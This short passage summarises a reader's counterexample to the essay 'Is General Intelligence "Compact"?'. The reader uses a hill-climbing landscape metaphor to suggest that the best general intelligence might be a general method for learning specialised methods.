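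*Is General Intelligence “Compact”?* suggests that the more structure the world has, the better a single method should do. One reader offered a counterexample. A simple climbing rule works about as well as anything can on a broad hill covered in random bumps. Knowing the terrain helps far more on a flat plain with a hundred tall, narrow spikes, but a searcher has to learn where each spike is. The reader thought the real world might combine simple laws with many accidents of history, in which case the best approach could be a general way of learning specialised methods.
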